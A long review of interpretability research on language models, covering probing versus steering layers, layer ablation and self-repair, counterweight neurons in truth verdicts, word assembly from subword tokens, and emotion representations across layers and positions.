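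The logit lens predicted the best steering layer much better than the trained probe did. For four of the five kinds of question, steering at the layer where the lens was most accurate achieved at least 99.7% of the largest effect. Billa's explanation is that the lens and steering both depend on the output directions. A vector that points towards the output direction for "Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" as long as the remaining layers don't change it much. The exception was geography, where the lens was more accurate at layer 25 than at layer 22, but steering at layer 25 achieved only 0.1% of the largest effect. For two of the other four kinds of question, the steering vector came from only three or four target prompts, so those results are less certain.

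The late layers that work for single-word answers may be the wrong ones for other behaviour. Billa also steered refusal in a small Llama model, where steering at the middle layer worked.

### How far apart are the best layers?

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (September 2026), a study of speech models, found a large gap between the best layer for probing and the best layer for steering in one case, and a very small gap in another. In Whisper, a probe for the speaker's gender worked best at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23. The correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was practically zero. For the speaker's age in HuBERT, the probe worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, with a correlation of 0.64. The two cases differ in both model and concept, so either could explain the different results.

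Training can affect the gap between the layers where a concept is easiest to read and the layers where steering works best. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually cleaning up a corrupted version of it. The models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same architecture but different training losses. In MDLM, probes were most accurate at layer 8, but steering was strongest at layers 5–7. In SEDD, layers 8–10 were best for both.

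Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found large gaps in three models that accept text, sound and images. They looked for the best layers to read and to steer emotions such as joy:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

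The paper reports a headline figure of 26 times stronger steering in the best zone than at the best reading layer, but this compares steering at four layers with steering at one. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a single vector at layer 18 raised the measured probability of joy by 0.15, about seven times the 0.02 increase at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer (numbering starts at 0), so a vector added there can't influence any further processing of that token.

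Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best at a similar depth in every model, between 48% and 74% of the way through the layers. Three models are few for such a claim, and in MiniCPM-o even steering at four layers had no clear effect, so the position of its peak is uncertain. Across layers, how easily a concept could be read correlated with how well steering worked, with coefficients between 0.36 and 0.55.

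### Reading stays easy after steering has faded

The distance between two peaks means little if one of the curves is nearly flat. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured both curves at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. From three eighths of the depth upward, each concept's AUROC varied by at most 0.04 within each model. This held for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question correctly.

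Steering depended far more on depth. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Depth | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.886 | −0.02 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| 31% | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 44% | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 63% | 0.948 | 0.07 | 0.970 | 1.10 |
| 88% | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

For truthfulness, the steering figure measures the increase, on a logarithmic scale, in the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, it measures the increase in the log-odds of a positive next word. The two columns use different units, so only their changes with depth are comparable.

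Truthfulness steering peaked at 31–44% of the depth in all three models and had lost more than three quarters of its strength from 75% onward. Sentiment steering stayed strong through the deepest layers tested. This may be because a late vector can directly raise the scores of words like "great" and "excellent", while true answers have no such words in common. The added vector was the same fraction of the activation's length at each layer, but that doesn't guarantee that it disturbed the model equally at every depth.

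Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best direction for reading differs from the best one for steering. Suppose that true and false statements differ by 1 along each of two axes, but that the variance within each class is 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The best probe gives the noisy second axis only a ninth of the weight of the first. Moving a typical false statement to where a typical true one lies requires an equal step along both. The researchers tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

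w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (average for true − average for false)

Σ contains the variances and covariances within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. The formula corrects strongly for noise when λ is small and approaches the plain difference of averages as λ grows. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the plain difference as the best probes were. A researcher who steers with a probe's weights and sees no effect may therefore be using the wrong direction at the right layer.

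### A decision that becomes causal at a certain depth

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested a decision made at one known token. Agents received a list of items and a request such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and had to either act or ask a question. All five models sometimes asked which draft the user meant when only one was addressed to Sam.

At the last token before the reply, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would ask. They then changed only the activation's score along the probe's direction. The smaller change moved it to the average for runs in which the model acted, and the larger one went beyond that by the full gap between the two averages. They chose the layer on training examples and recorded how many needless questions turned into actions on new ones:

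| Model | Depth of chosen layer | Flipped by larger change | Flipped by smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% |

Random directions flipped none of the decisions at these layers, but the researchers tested them only with the smaller change. In four of the models, the high rates depended on pushing the score well beyond its usual value for acting.

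The effect began abruptly. In Qwen, the larger change flipped 0% at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. In Phi-4, the rate stayed at 100% from layer 22 to layer 34. Gemma and OLMo also had plateaus. Qwen's could begin at layer 28, but the researchers tested no higher layer. We would expect a plateau if the model forms the decision by a certain depth and the residual stream then carries it to later layers.

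The decision was readable well before the probe's direction had any causal effect. This early readability is less impressive because, in Qwen, a classifier given only the prompt's words and simple properties also predicted the decision, with an AUROC of 0.93–0.99.

A second probe could read whether the request was really ambiguous, but this seemed to play no part in the model's decision to ask a question. In every model except Phi-4, the activations clearly marked the request as unambiguous even when the model asked. The researchers altered this score in two models, Qwen and Gemma. Shifting it strongly towards unambiguous removed at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Making clear requests look ambiguous induced one question in 25 attempts, but that sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar case in Gemma.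 A direction at layer 18 showed whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

Even at the right layer, the probe's direction was sometimes less effective than another, which Zavattari and colleagues computed from the difference between instructions to always ask and instructions to never ask. In Gemma, the smaller change along this second direction flipped all 76 decisions, compared with nine along the probe's direction.

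Knowing the causal layers also gave little guidance on where to retrain the models. To stop the needless questions, the researchers trained either all layers or only those around the causal site. Training only the layers around the causal site worked better in Qwen and worse in three other models, while in Phi-4 the outcome varied between runs. Hase and colleagues found something similar for facts, although the behaviour and the editing method were different.

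### The belief layer

Another way to pick out one layer is to find where a concept's score grows fastest. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, averaged the probe score over texts that contain a concept and looked for the largest rise from one layer to the next:

belief layer = the layer l with the largest value of (average score at l − average score at l−1)

The paper calls this depth the "belief point". In Gemma-2-2B, it was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

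The measure shows where the activations move most sharply towards the concept's direction, but most of the score may come from other layers. In the eight-layer example, the belief layer would be layer 4, which adds 1.1 to a final score of 4.0, and the model refuses even without it. The average also covers only texts that contain the concept. If the score rose just as much for harmless texts, the layer would still count as the belief layer, even though the probe could distinguish the two kinds of text no better than before. Some of the rise may also occur because the activations get longer.

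A high score at the belief layer also doesn't mean that the model is about to act on the concept. Palit and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to find features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the next token. Removing them lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time but lowered the score by just 0.7. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score changed the next token in 25% of cases. These tests covered only one token, so removing the features might still affect what the model writes later.

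### The best case for localisation

The agent experiment is the strongest evidence here that a decision depends on a narrow part of the model. Changing a single score at one token and one layer reversed between 72% and 100% of decisions, while in some models the same method had no effect a few layers lower. Truthfulness steering also worked best in a fairly narrow range of depths in three model families. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a single activation recovered nearly half of the probability that added noise had removed.

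These results are stronger evidence of where an intervention can change the decision than of where the model computes it. Changing an activation at layer 22 can override the work of all the layers up to that point. The abrupt onset in the agent experiment suggests that later layers use the altered score if the change is made past a certain depth. If it is made earlier, they may still recompute the decision from other information. Both observations could hold even if no single layer produced the decision.

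The experiments also concern different senses of "decided":

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | Sense of "decided" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy in Billa and Sadeghi and Becker | How well a probe recovers the concept | Readable |
| Belief layer in Palit and colleagues | Where the probe score rises fastest | Readable, with no test of use |
| Causal tracing in Meng and colleagues | Whether a clean activation restores the answer | Causally used |
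| Weight edits in Hase and colleagues | Whether new weights can override a fact | None, only where control is possible |
| Steering in Wang and colleagues | Whether an added vector changes the output | Causal influence, perhaps by an unusual route |
| Flipped decisions in Zavattari and colleagues | Whether changing one score reverses the choice | Causally used, most clearly with the smaller change |

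None of them measures commitment, which would require following an unaltered run to see when its outcome stops changing. An intervention could still reverse Phi-4's decision at layer 34 of 40, but this doesn't show whether the model had already committed, because it might never have reversed the decision without the intervention.

Whether an activation has a causal effect also depends on which outcome researchers measure. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) studied reasoning in which Qwen3.5-4B mentions several candidate answers before choosing one. Just before the model named one candidate, the researchers replaced its layer-20 activation with one from just before it named another. This often changed which candidate it named next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

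## What happens to a concept when one layer is removed or altered?

A language model with one of its middle layers removed usually still predicts the same next word. Other layers can do similar work, and later components often compensate for part of what was removed, so deleting a layer is a poor way to measure how much it contributes. Researchers using more precise interventions have found that, in one narrow task, a single pair of neurons or even one neuron has a large effect on the answer.

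### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, altered the layers of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In one test they skipped a single layer, so the residual stream passed by it unchanged. In another they swapped the order of two neighbouring layers. They measured how often the most likely next token stayed the same, using about a million tokens of ordinary text.

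Removing or swapping layers away from the ends of the stack left 72–95% of the models' top predictions unchanged. Removing or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding because it converts each token's vector into the form that later layers use.

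In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. If layer 12 relied heavily on what layer 11 had just added, running layer 12 first should have been very damaging, so neighbouring layers must do a good deal of work that doesn't depend on their order. Two differences may explain why Kim and Lim still found large joint effects among groups of adjacent layers. Their measure, perplexity, also rises when a model becomes less confident without changing its top word, and some of their largest effects involved three or more layers.

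### Why surviving a deletion shows redundancy

In the eight-layer example, the model still refused after losing any one layer, although seven of the eight had added to the score. A next-word prediction can also stay the same if several layers support the same word. Deleting a single layer can therefore show that the model doesn't need that layer, but not that the layer contributes nothing.

The share of surviving predictions is also a coarse measure. A word could still rank first after its probability fell from 90% to 40%. Even in the best case, 95% agreement means the deletion changed about 50,000 predictions in a million. A layer that matters mainly for rare kinds of text, such as requests for dangerous information, could look unimportant in an average over ordinary web pages.

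Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the residual stream. Since each layer adds to a running sum, training can build many short, parallel paths through the network, and breaking one leaves the others in place. For a concept such as harm, this would mean that several layers each carry part of the evidence. But the experiment measured next-word predictions rather than concepts, so it supports this only indirectly.

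### Four proposed stages of inference

The different effects of deletion at different depths led Lad and colleagues to propose that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers are thought to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join word pieces and nearby words into whole words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletion does severe damage |
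| Feature engineering | Work out properties of the text | Probes for meaning become more accurate, while the next word remains uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates and features that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress particular words become common, and MLP outputs grow |

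To study the second stage, the researchers trained probes to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the layer where accuracy peaked, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions for the next word, so the probes could read the word's meaning well before the model's next-word prediction became clear.

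The third stage is named for neurons that predict better in groups. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers selected 32 neurons that promote or suppress particular words and tested how well they predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons did about as well as the model, and groups of word-promoting neurons did better. These neurons first appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through its layers. Word-suppressing neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

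For the final stage, the researchers ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the upper half of the model made its predictions more confident, which fits the idea that these layers narrow down the candidates.

Deleting layers provides little evidence for a boundary between the second and third stages, because models still work after losing a layer from either. The evidence for that boundary comes mainly from the probes, the logit lens and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues note that one layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the four stages as a hypothesis.

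### Later layers that make up for a loss

Redundancy explains only part of the robustness. When researchers remove a component, later components often change their output in a way that partly restores the original prediction, an effect known as self-repair.

Researchers compare two quantities when they remove a component from a model. The component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect of removing it also includes every change that follows in later layers. *The Hydra Effect* reports that the total effect is smaller than the direct effect for most layers of a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because the removal should also damage anything that relied on the component.

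The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, removing the attention output at layer 18 made the attention output at layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted word, while the contributions of other attention layers hardly changed.

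In the intact model, many late MLPs lowered the logit of the word the model was about to predict. When the researchers removed an attention layer that had been promoting the word, these MLPs lowered it less. Attention provided most of the compensation for removals in the earlier layers, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer had contributed 1 logit, removing it would lower the final logit by only about 0.3. A researcher who ranked layers by the effect of removing them could easily overlook such a layer.

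An earlier hypothesis was that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. The paper conjectures that training updates may occasionally break components and favor networks that still work when this happens.

### Why normalisation can look like repair

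Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the effect also occurs with single attention heads and ordinary text. They removed heads one at a time from several models and defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later changes more than made up for the loss, so the correct word's logit was higher without the head than with it.

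Self-repair even occurred in the last attention layer of models that had no later component able to respond. The cause was normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

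If the correct word has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost, even though no other part of the network has taken over the head's function.

On average, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. It covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, and they capped each percentage between 0 and 100 because the uncapped values were often extreme. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount wherever repair is incomplete.

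They also found individual MLP neurons that behave like the late MLPs in DeepMind's model. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the single most active of these neurons often offset at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect, but different neurons did this on different prompts.

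Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Some of it may happen because several heads can do the same job. The earliest head would normally do the job and mark it as done, and a later head would do it only if the mark were missing. But Rushing and Nanda note that some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have replacements.

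### Opposition that exists before anything is removed

The neurons that subtract less after a removal must already be subtracting in the intact model. This kind of opposition seems common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major families of open models. The correction occurs on nearly all tokens and adjusts to what the preceding layer added. They hypothesise that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit.

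Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further, arguing that opposition of this kind is the general explanation for self-repair. In their account, later components always respond to an earlier signal in fixed proportion, and many of them oppose it. When researchers remove the signal, that opposition disappears too, without any component detecting damage and starting to compensate.

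The two accounts can predict the same result for an ordinary ablation. Suppose a later component contributes 0 to the right answer in the intact model and 1 after the removal. It could be a backup that has switched on, or a component whose contribution always rises in proportion to the signal lost. To distinguish them, researchers need to weaken the signal gradually. At half strength, the proportional component should already contribute 0.5, while a backup that switches on only when the signal is gone should still contribute 0.

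### A scale for the strength of an ablation

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. They then looked for neurons that strongly influence the verdict, which they call the core, and set each core neuron's activation to:

a(λ) = m + λ × (a_own − a_partner) / 2

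Here a_own is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, a_partner is its activation on the paired statement, and m is the average of the two. The number λ is the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, the scale is then:

| Dose λ | Activation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | The normal signal |
| 0 | 4 | No signal for either true or false |
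| −1 | 2 | The signal from the false statement |
| −2 | 0 | The neuron set to zero |

Setting this neuron to zero not only removes its signal but also pushes the model beyond the normal signal for "false". On the false statement, zero is a dose of +2, which would strengthen the original signal. If the two activations were 6 and 5 instead, zero would be a dose of −11 for the true statement. The same ablation can therefore be a very different intervention from one statement to the next, which may account for some of the noise in studies of self-repair.

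At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one from the paired statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. According to their account, this contribution should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the core gives no signal. The slope γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. The component is a counterweight if γ is negative, because it opposes the core's signal, and a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the signal on.

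A counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model, where λ is 1, so it appears to be inactive. It contributes 1 when λ is 0, and 2 when λ is −1. An observer who saw only the results before and after an ablation would probably call it a backup, although own and γ never changed.

### How well the line fits

From the models' weights, Ahmad and colleagues selected the components that most strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. The core could influence 81 of them, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. As the dose fell, one counterweight in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the preference for the right verdict by 2.1 logits to raising it by 3.9.

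A nonzero slope shows that a component responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. To test for linearity, the researchers fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the held-out results at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was about 9% of the range of a component's contribution. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these components, though other smooth curves might fit as well. The line also needed a separate "own" term for true and for false statements. Without it, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing the average. Below −1 the response levelled off, so the line applies only to doses between −1 and +1.

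The researchers could partly predict the strength of the response without running the model. They compared the direction in which a core neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions from which a later component reads. The closer the match, the larger the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55–0.82 in the four models. This suggests the response comes from connections already in the weights. But the comparison doesn't show whether a component supports or opposes the core, and it predicts the component's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

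Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures could be correct, because removing a whole head's output often shortens the final vector, while replacing one neuron's value with its value from a nearly identical statement may not.

The proportional account also fits part of the evidence from DeepMind's model, where the late MLPs already opposed the predicted word and compensation was approximately linear. It is less clear whether the account explains the attention layer that took on a larger role. The closest evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. Of the ten attention heads the intervention could affect, seven fitted the linear pattern and three did not. All seven were counterweights, including heads that earlier researchers had described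 as backups.

The researchers chose the 81 components for their connection to truth-related words, so the sample also can't be used to estimate how much of all self-repair comes from counterweights. Under either account, though, the measured effect of removing one component understates what it was doing.

### One or two neurons with a large share of the verdict

The same experiments provide some of the strongest evidence for localisation. In each model, the core consisted of only one or two MLP neurons. The researchers gave these neurons their activations from the paired statement, which is a dose of −1, and measured how well the model still separated true from false:

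| Model | Core neurons | Separation before | Separation after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | One in layer 18 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | One each in layers 28 and 33 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One each in layers 22 and 24 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | One each in layers 19 and 20 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Separation is how far the logit for the right verdict exceeds the logit for the wrong one, summed over the two statements in a pair. Changing a single MLP neuron in Llama-3-8B cuts the separation by more than half, even though the model has about 459,000 of them. Similar results in four separately trained models make a coincidence unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed these neurons because their activations differed most sharply between true and false statements, so in this case the neurons from which the verdict was easiest to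 read were also important for producing it.

The swap gives the model the opposite signal instead of no signal, so if the core carried the entire verdict, the separation would reverse from 7.78 to −7.78, a reduction of 200% rather than 100%. If the separation changes linearly with the dose, removing the core's signal without reversing it would reduce the separation by only about 26–28%. That is a large effect for one or two neurons, but the rest of the network would still carry most of the verdict.

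All four swapped models still separated true from false in the right direction on average, even with the core signalling the wrong answer, which confirms that other components also carry the distinction. The two-neuron cores also show some redundancy between layers. At low doses, altering both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the two separate changes, because when only one neuron was altered, the other still carried the signal.

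A neuron at layer 18 can strongly affect the verdict, but the lower layers must first identify the subject, recall the relevant fact and compare it with the statement. The neuron in Llama promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so it may lie at a bottleneck where the model turns the result of this work into an answer.

The task itself makes a narrow point of this kind more likely. The model is told to answer true or false, reads a short statement and answers in the next word. The researchers measured only that position and included only pairs that the model had judged correctly. By contrast, whether a request is harmful may depend on its purpose, its details and several earlier messages, and the model's response needn't be one of two fixed words. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to other tasks, especially ones where the model writes longer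 text.

### Steering at one layer or at several

The same opposition could affect steering. If later components counteract a signal in proportion to its strength, they should counteract it more when researchers strengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues tested weakened and reversed signals, not strengthened ones, so this is an extrapolation. Patrawala and colleagues similarly suggest that correction by the next layer helps explain why weak steering often fails.

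In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Probes on the activations predicted the ratings well, but adding a probe's direction at a single layer didn't change the ratings. Probes at higher layers showed that the added happiness was readable at first but faded within a few layers. When the researchers added the directions at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output and the ratings changed.

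Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, but it could have other causes. A concept's direction can change between layers, so a probe at a later layer may give a low score to a vector that is still in the residual stream. Adding vectors at eight layers may also have a stronger combined effect than adding one, so a fair comparison would need a single vector of the same combined strength.

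The choice of direction mattered. Single-layer steering worked with a vector made from the difference between two averages, such as those for happy and unhappy passages. The failure may therefore partly reflect the difference between directions that are good for reading and those that are good for steering, which Sadeghi and Becker also observed.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered five neighbouring layers together in the same Llama model. They did this for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations (those in which a mistake could do serious harm). To choose the layers, they first steered each layer separately and measured how far this moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of a conversation. The effect was spread over neighbouring layers, so they chose the five-layer window with the largest total effect.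 This was layers 11–15 for deception and layers 6–10 for the other two.

A spread of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that each layer contributes separately to the concept. A vector added at layer 11 can remain in the residual stream at layer 12, so steering at either layer may influence the same later component. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the window before the main tests, and they don't compare steering across it with equally strong steering at one layer.

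Even with five layers, steering sometimes changed the model's judgement much more than its writing. On real conversations unlike the training data, the strongest push towards "high-stakes" moved the yes-or-no judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. The same push raised another language model's rating of how high-stakes the model's replies were only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

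## How does a concept's representation change as the text grows?

As a text grows, a transformer with causal attention may represent a concept differently at each new token, but the vectors at earlier tokens don't change. In "The bank was muddy", "muddy" can't affect the vector at "bank", so the model can represent this as a river bank only at "muddy" or later.

*Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) explains that the same limit applies to keys, the vectors that help determine how strongly later positions attend to a token. According to the paper, this can make garden-path sentences hard for models, because the correct reading depends on later words. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb, but its key can reflect only "The old man".

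### Giving the model a second reading

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) compares the sentences "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The vectors for "She loves summer" are the same in both, so averaging the vectors at all positions makes the sentences look more alike than they are.

Their solution is to give the model the text twice and use only the vectors from the second copy, where even the first word's vector can include information from the whole first copy. They tested this in Mistral-7B with sentences that shared an opening but had different endings. Some endings paraphrased a reference sentence's ending, and others meant something else. They averaged the vectors for the shared opening only. These averages would have been identical with only one copy of each sentence, but in the second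 copy they were usually closer to the reference sentence's average when the endings agreed in meaning.

On a standard benchmark for comparing texts, repeating the input text raised Mistral-7B's average score by nearly 10 points without extra training. Fine-tuning the model for the task reduced the gain to only about 0.7%. Reading only the last token worked fairly well on clean sentences, but failed when the researchers added one random token to the end. So the last position can hold the meaning of a whole sentence, but not reliably.

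Repetition helps with other tasks too. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that models labelled individual words better with each further repetition. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that when models answered without reasoning first, repeating the prompt improved their answers in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. With reasoning, the effect was neutral or slightly positive. A second copy also gives the model more positions in which to compute, so better answers alone don't prove that the missing context was the problem, and Springer and colleagues' test on shared openings is more direct evidence that it was.

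### Assembling a word from its pieces

The same delay occurs within a word split into several tokens. If a model receives "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness", only the last piece can represent the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell real words from shuffled pieces in Llama2-7B. It was up to 89% accurate at the last piece but 61% at the one before.

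The researchers also took words that are normally one token and split them into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the embedding of the original word than to that of any other token. The share of words for which this was true was low in the first few layers, rose above 80% at layer 15 and then declined, perhaps because the model had begun to represent the next token instead. For words with no token of their own, they inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model reproduced 64% of the words from vectors at layers 5–7, but it did not reproduce 22.6% from any layer.

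Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the pieces of a split word at the last position and that MLPs then retrieve the full word. In their tests on split words with common suffixes, removing the MLP outputs that resembled the full word cut recovery from 85% to 18%, although this affected only about 5% of layers. Removing random MLP outputs had little effect.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the start of this process to a single layer of the same model. They paired splits that the model reconstructs well with splits that it reconstructs badly, and measured success by how similar the result was to the vector for the unsplit word:

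| Pair | What the two splits share | Copied from the good run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | Last piece | Attention output at layer 1 | 53% |
| "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | First piece | Attention output at layer 1 | 1% |
| "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | First piece | MLP output at layer 1 | 53% |

The words are examples, and the percentages are averages over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. Layer 1 is the second layer (numbering starts at 0). Its attention brings in a signal about the first piece, and its MLP combines that signal with the last piece. Gradually scaling the MLP's output changed the reconstruction smoothly, which is evidence against the idea that the model looks up each word as a separate stored entry.

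Across twelve models, this assembly happened in the first 6–30% of layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' first test, the result became easy to read only in much later layers, because that test requires the vector to resemble the word's input embedding. The patching results are good evidence for localisation, but they cover only single words, and even for those, a single layer's attention or MLP output closed only about half of the gap.

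### Emotion by layer and token position

Emotion is usually a property of a passage rather than a single word, so evidence for it can accumulate over many tokens. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) identified directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence the model's behaviour. According to the summary in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), the arrangement of these directions resembles the way people rate emotions. The main axis of this arrangement correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is).

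Van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two open models, but at different depths. In Gemma-4-E4B, valence was strong in early layers and collapsed towards later ones, while in Apertus-8B it was absent in early layers and emerged in the middle. A layer that works well for reading emotion in one model may therefore work poorly in another.

Other studies mostly locate emotion in the middle layers. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe distinguished ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy at layer 11, and accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17. However, a classifier that used only the words in the text reached 54.6%, so much of what the probe detected may have been vocabulary. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) examined each layer's attention and MLP outputs separately in six models. Emotion was easiest to read at 43–75% of the model's depth in attention outputs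 and at 43–97% in MLP outputs. These texts contained obvious emotional keywords, and the best AUROC was at least 0.998 in every model, so small differences in score may determine which layer ranks highest.

A concept's representation depends on the position in the text as well as the layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the last five tokens of each text in Llama 3.2 1B and found that the emotion signal grew steadily stronger towards the last one, as we would expect if later positions accumulate information from earlier ones. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that emotion was still detectable after hundreds of tokens.

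### When the context gives words new relations

A long context can also reorganise how a model represents familiar words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on an invented map, for example a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving at random from one square to a neighbouring one. The map never appeared in the text, so the model had to learn which words were neighbours to predict a valid next word.

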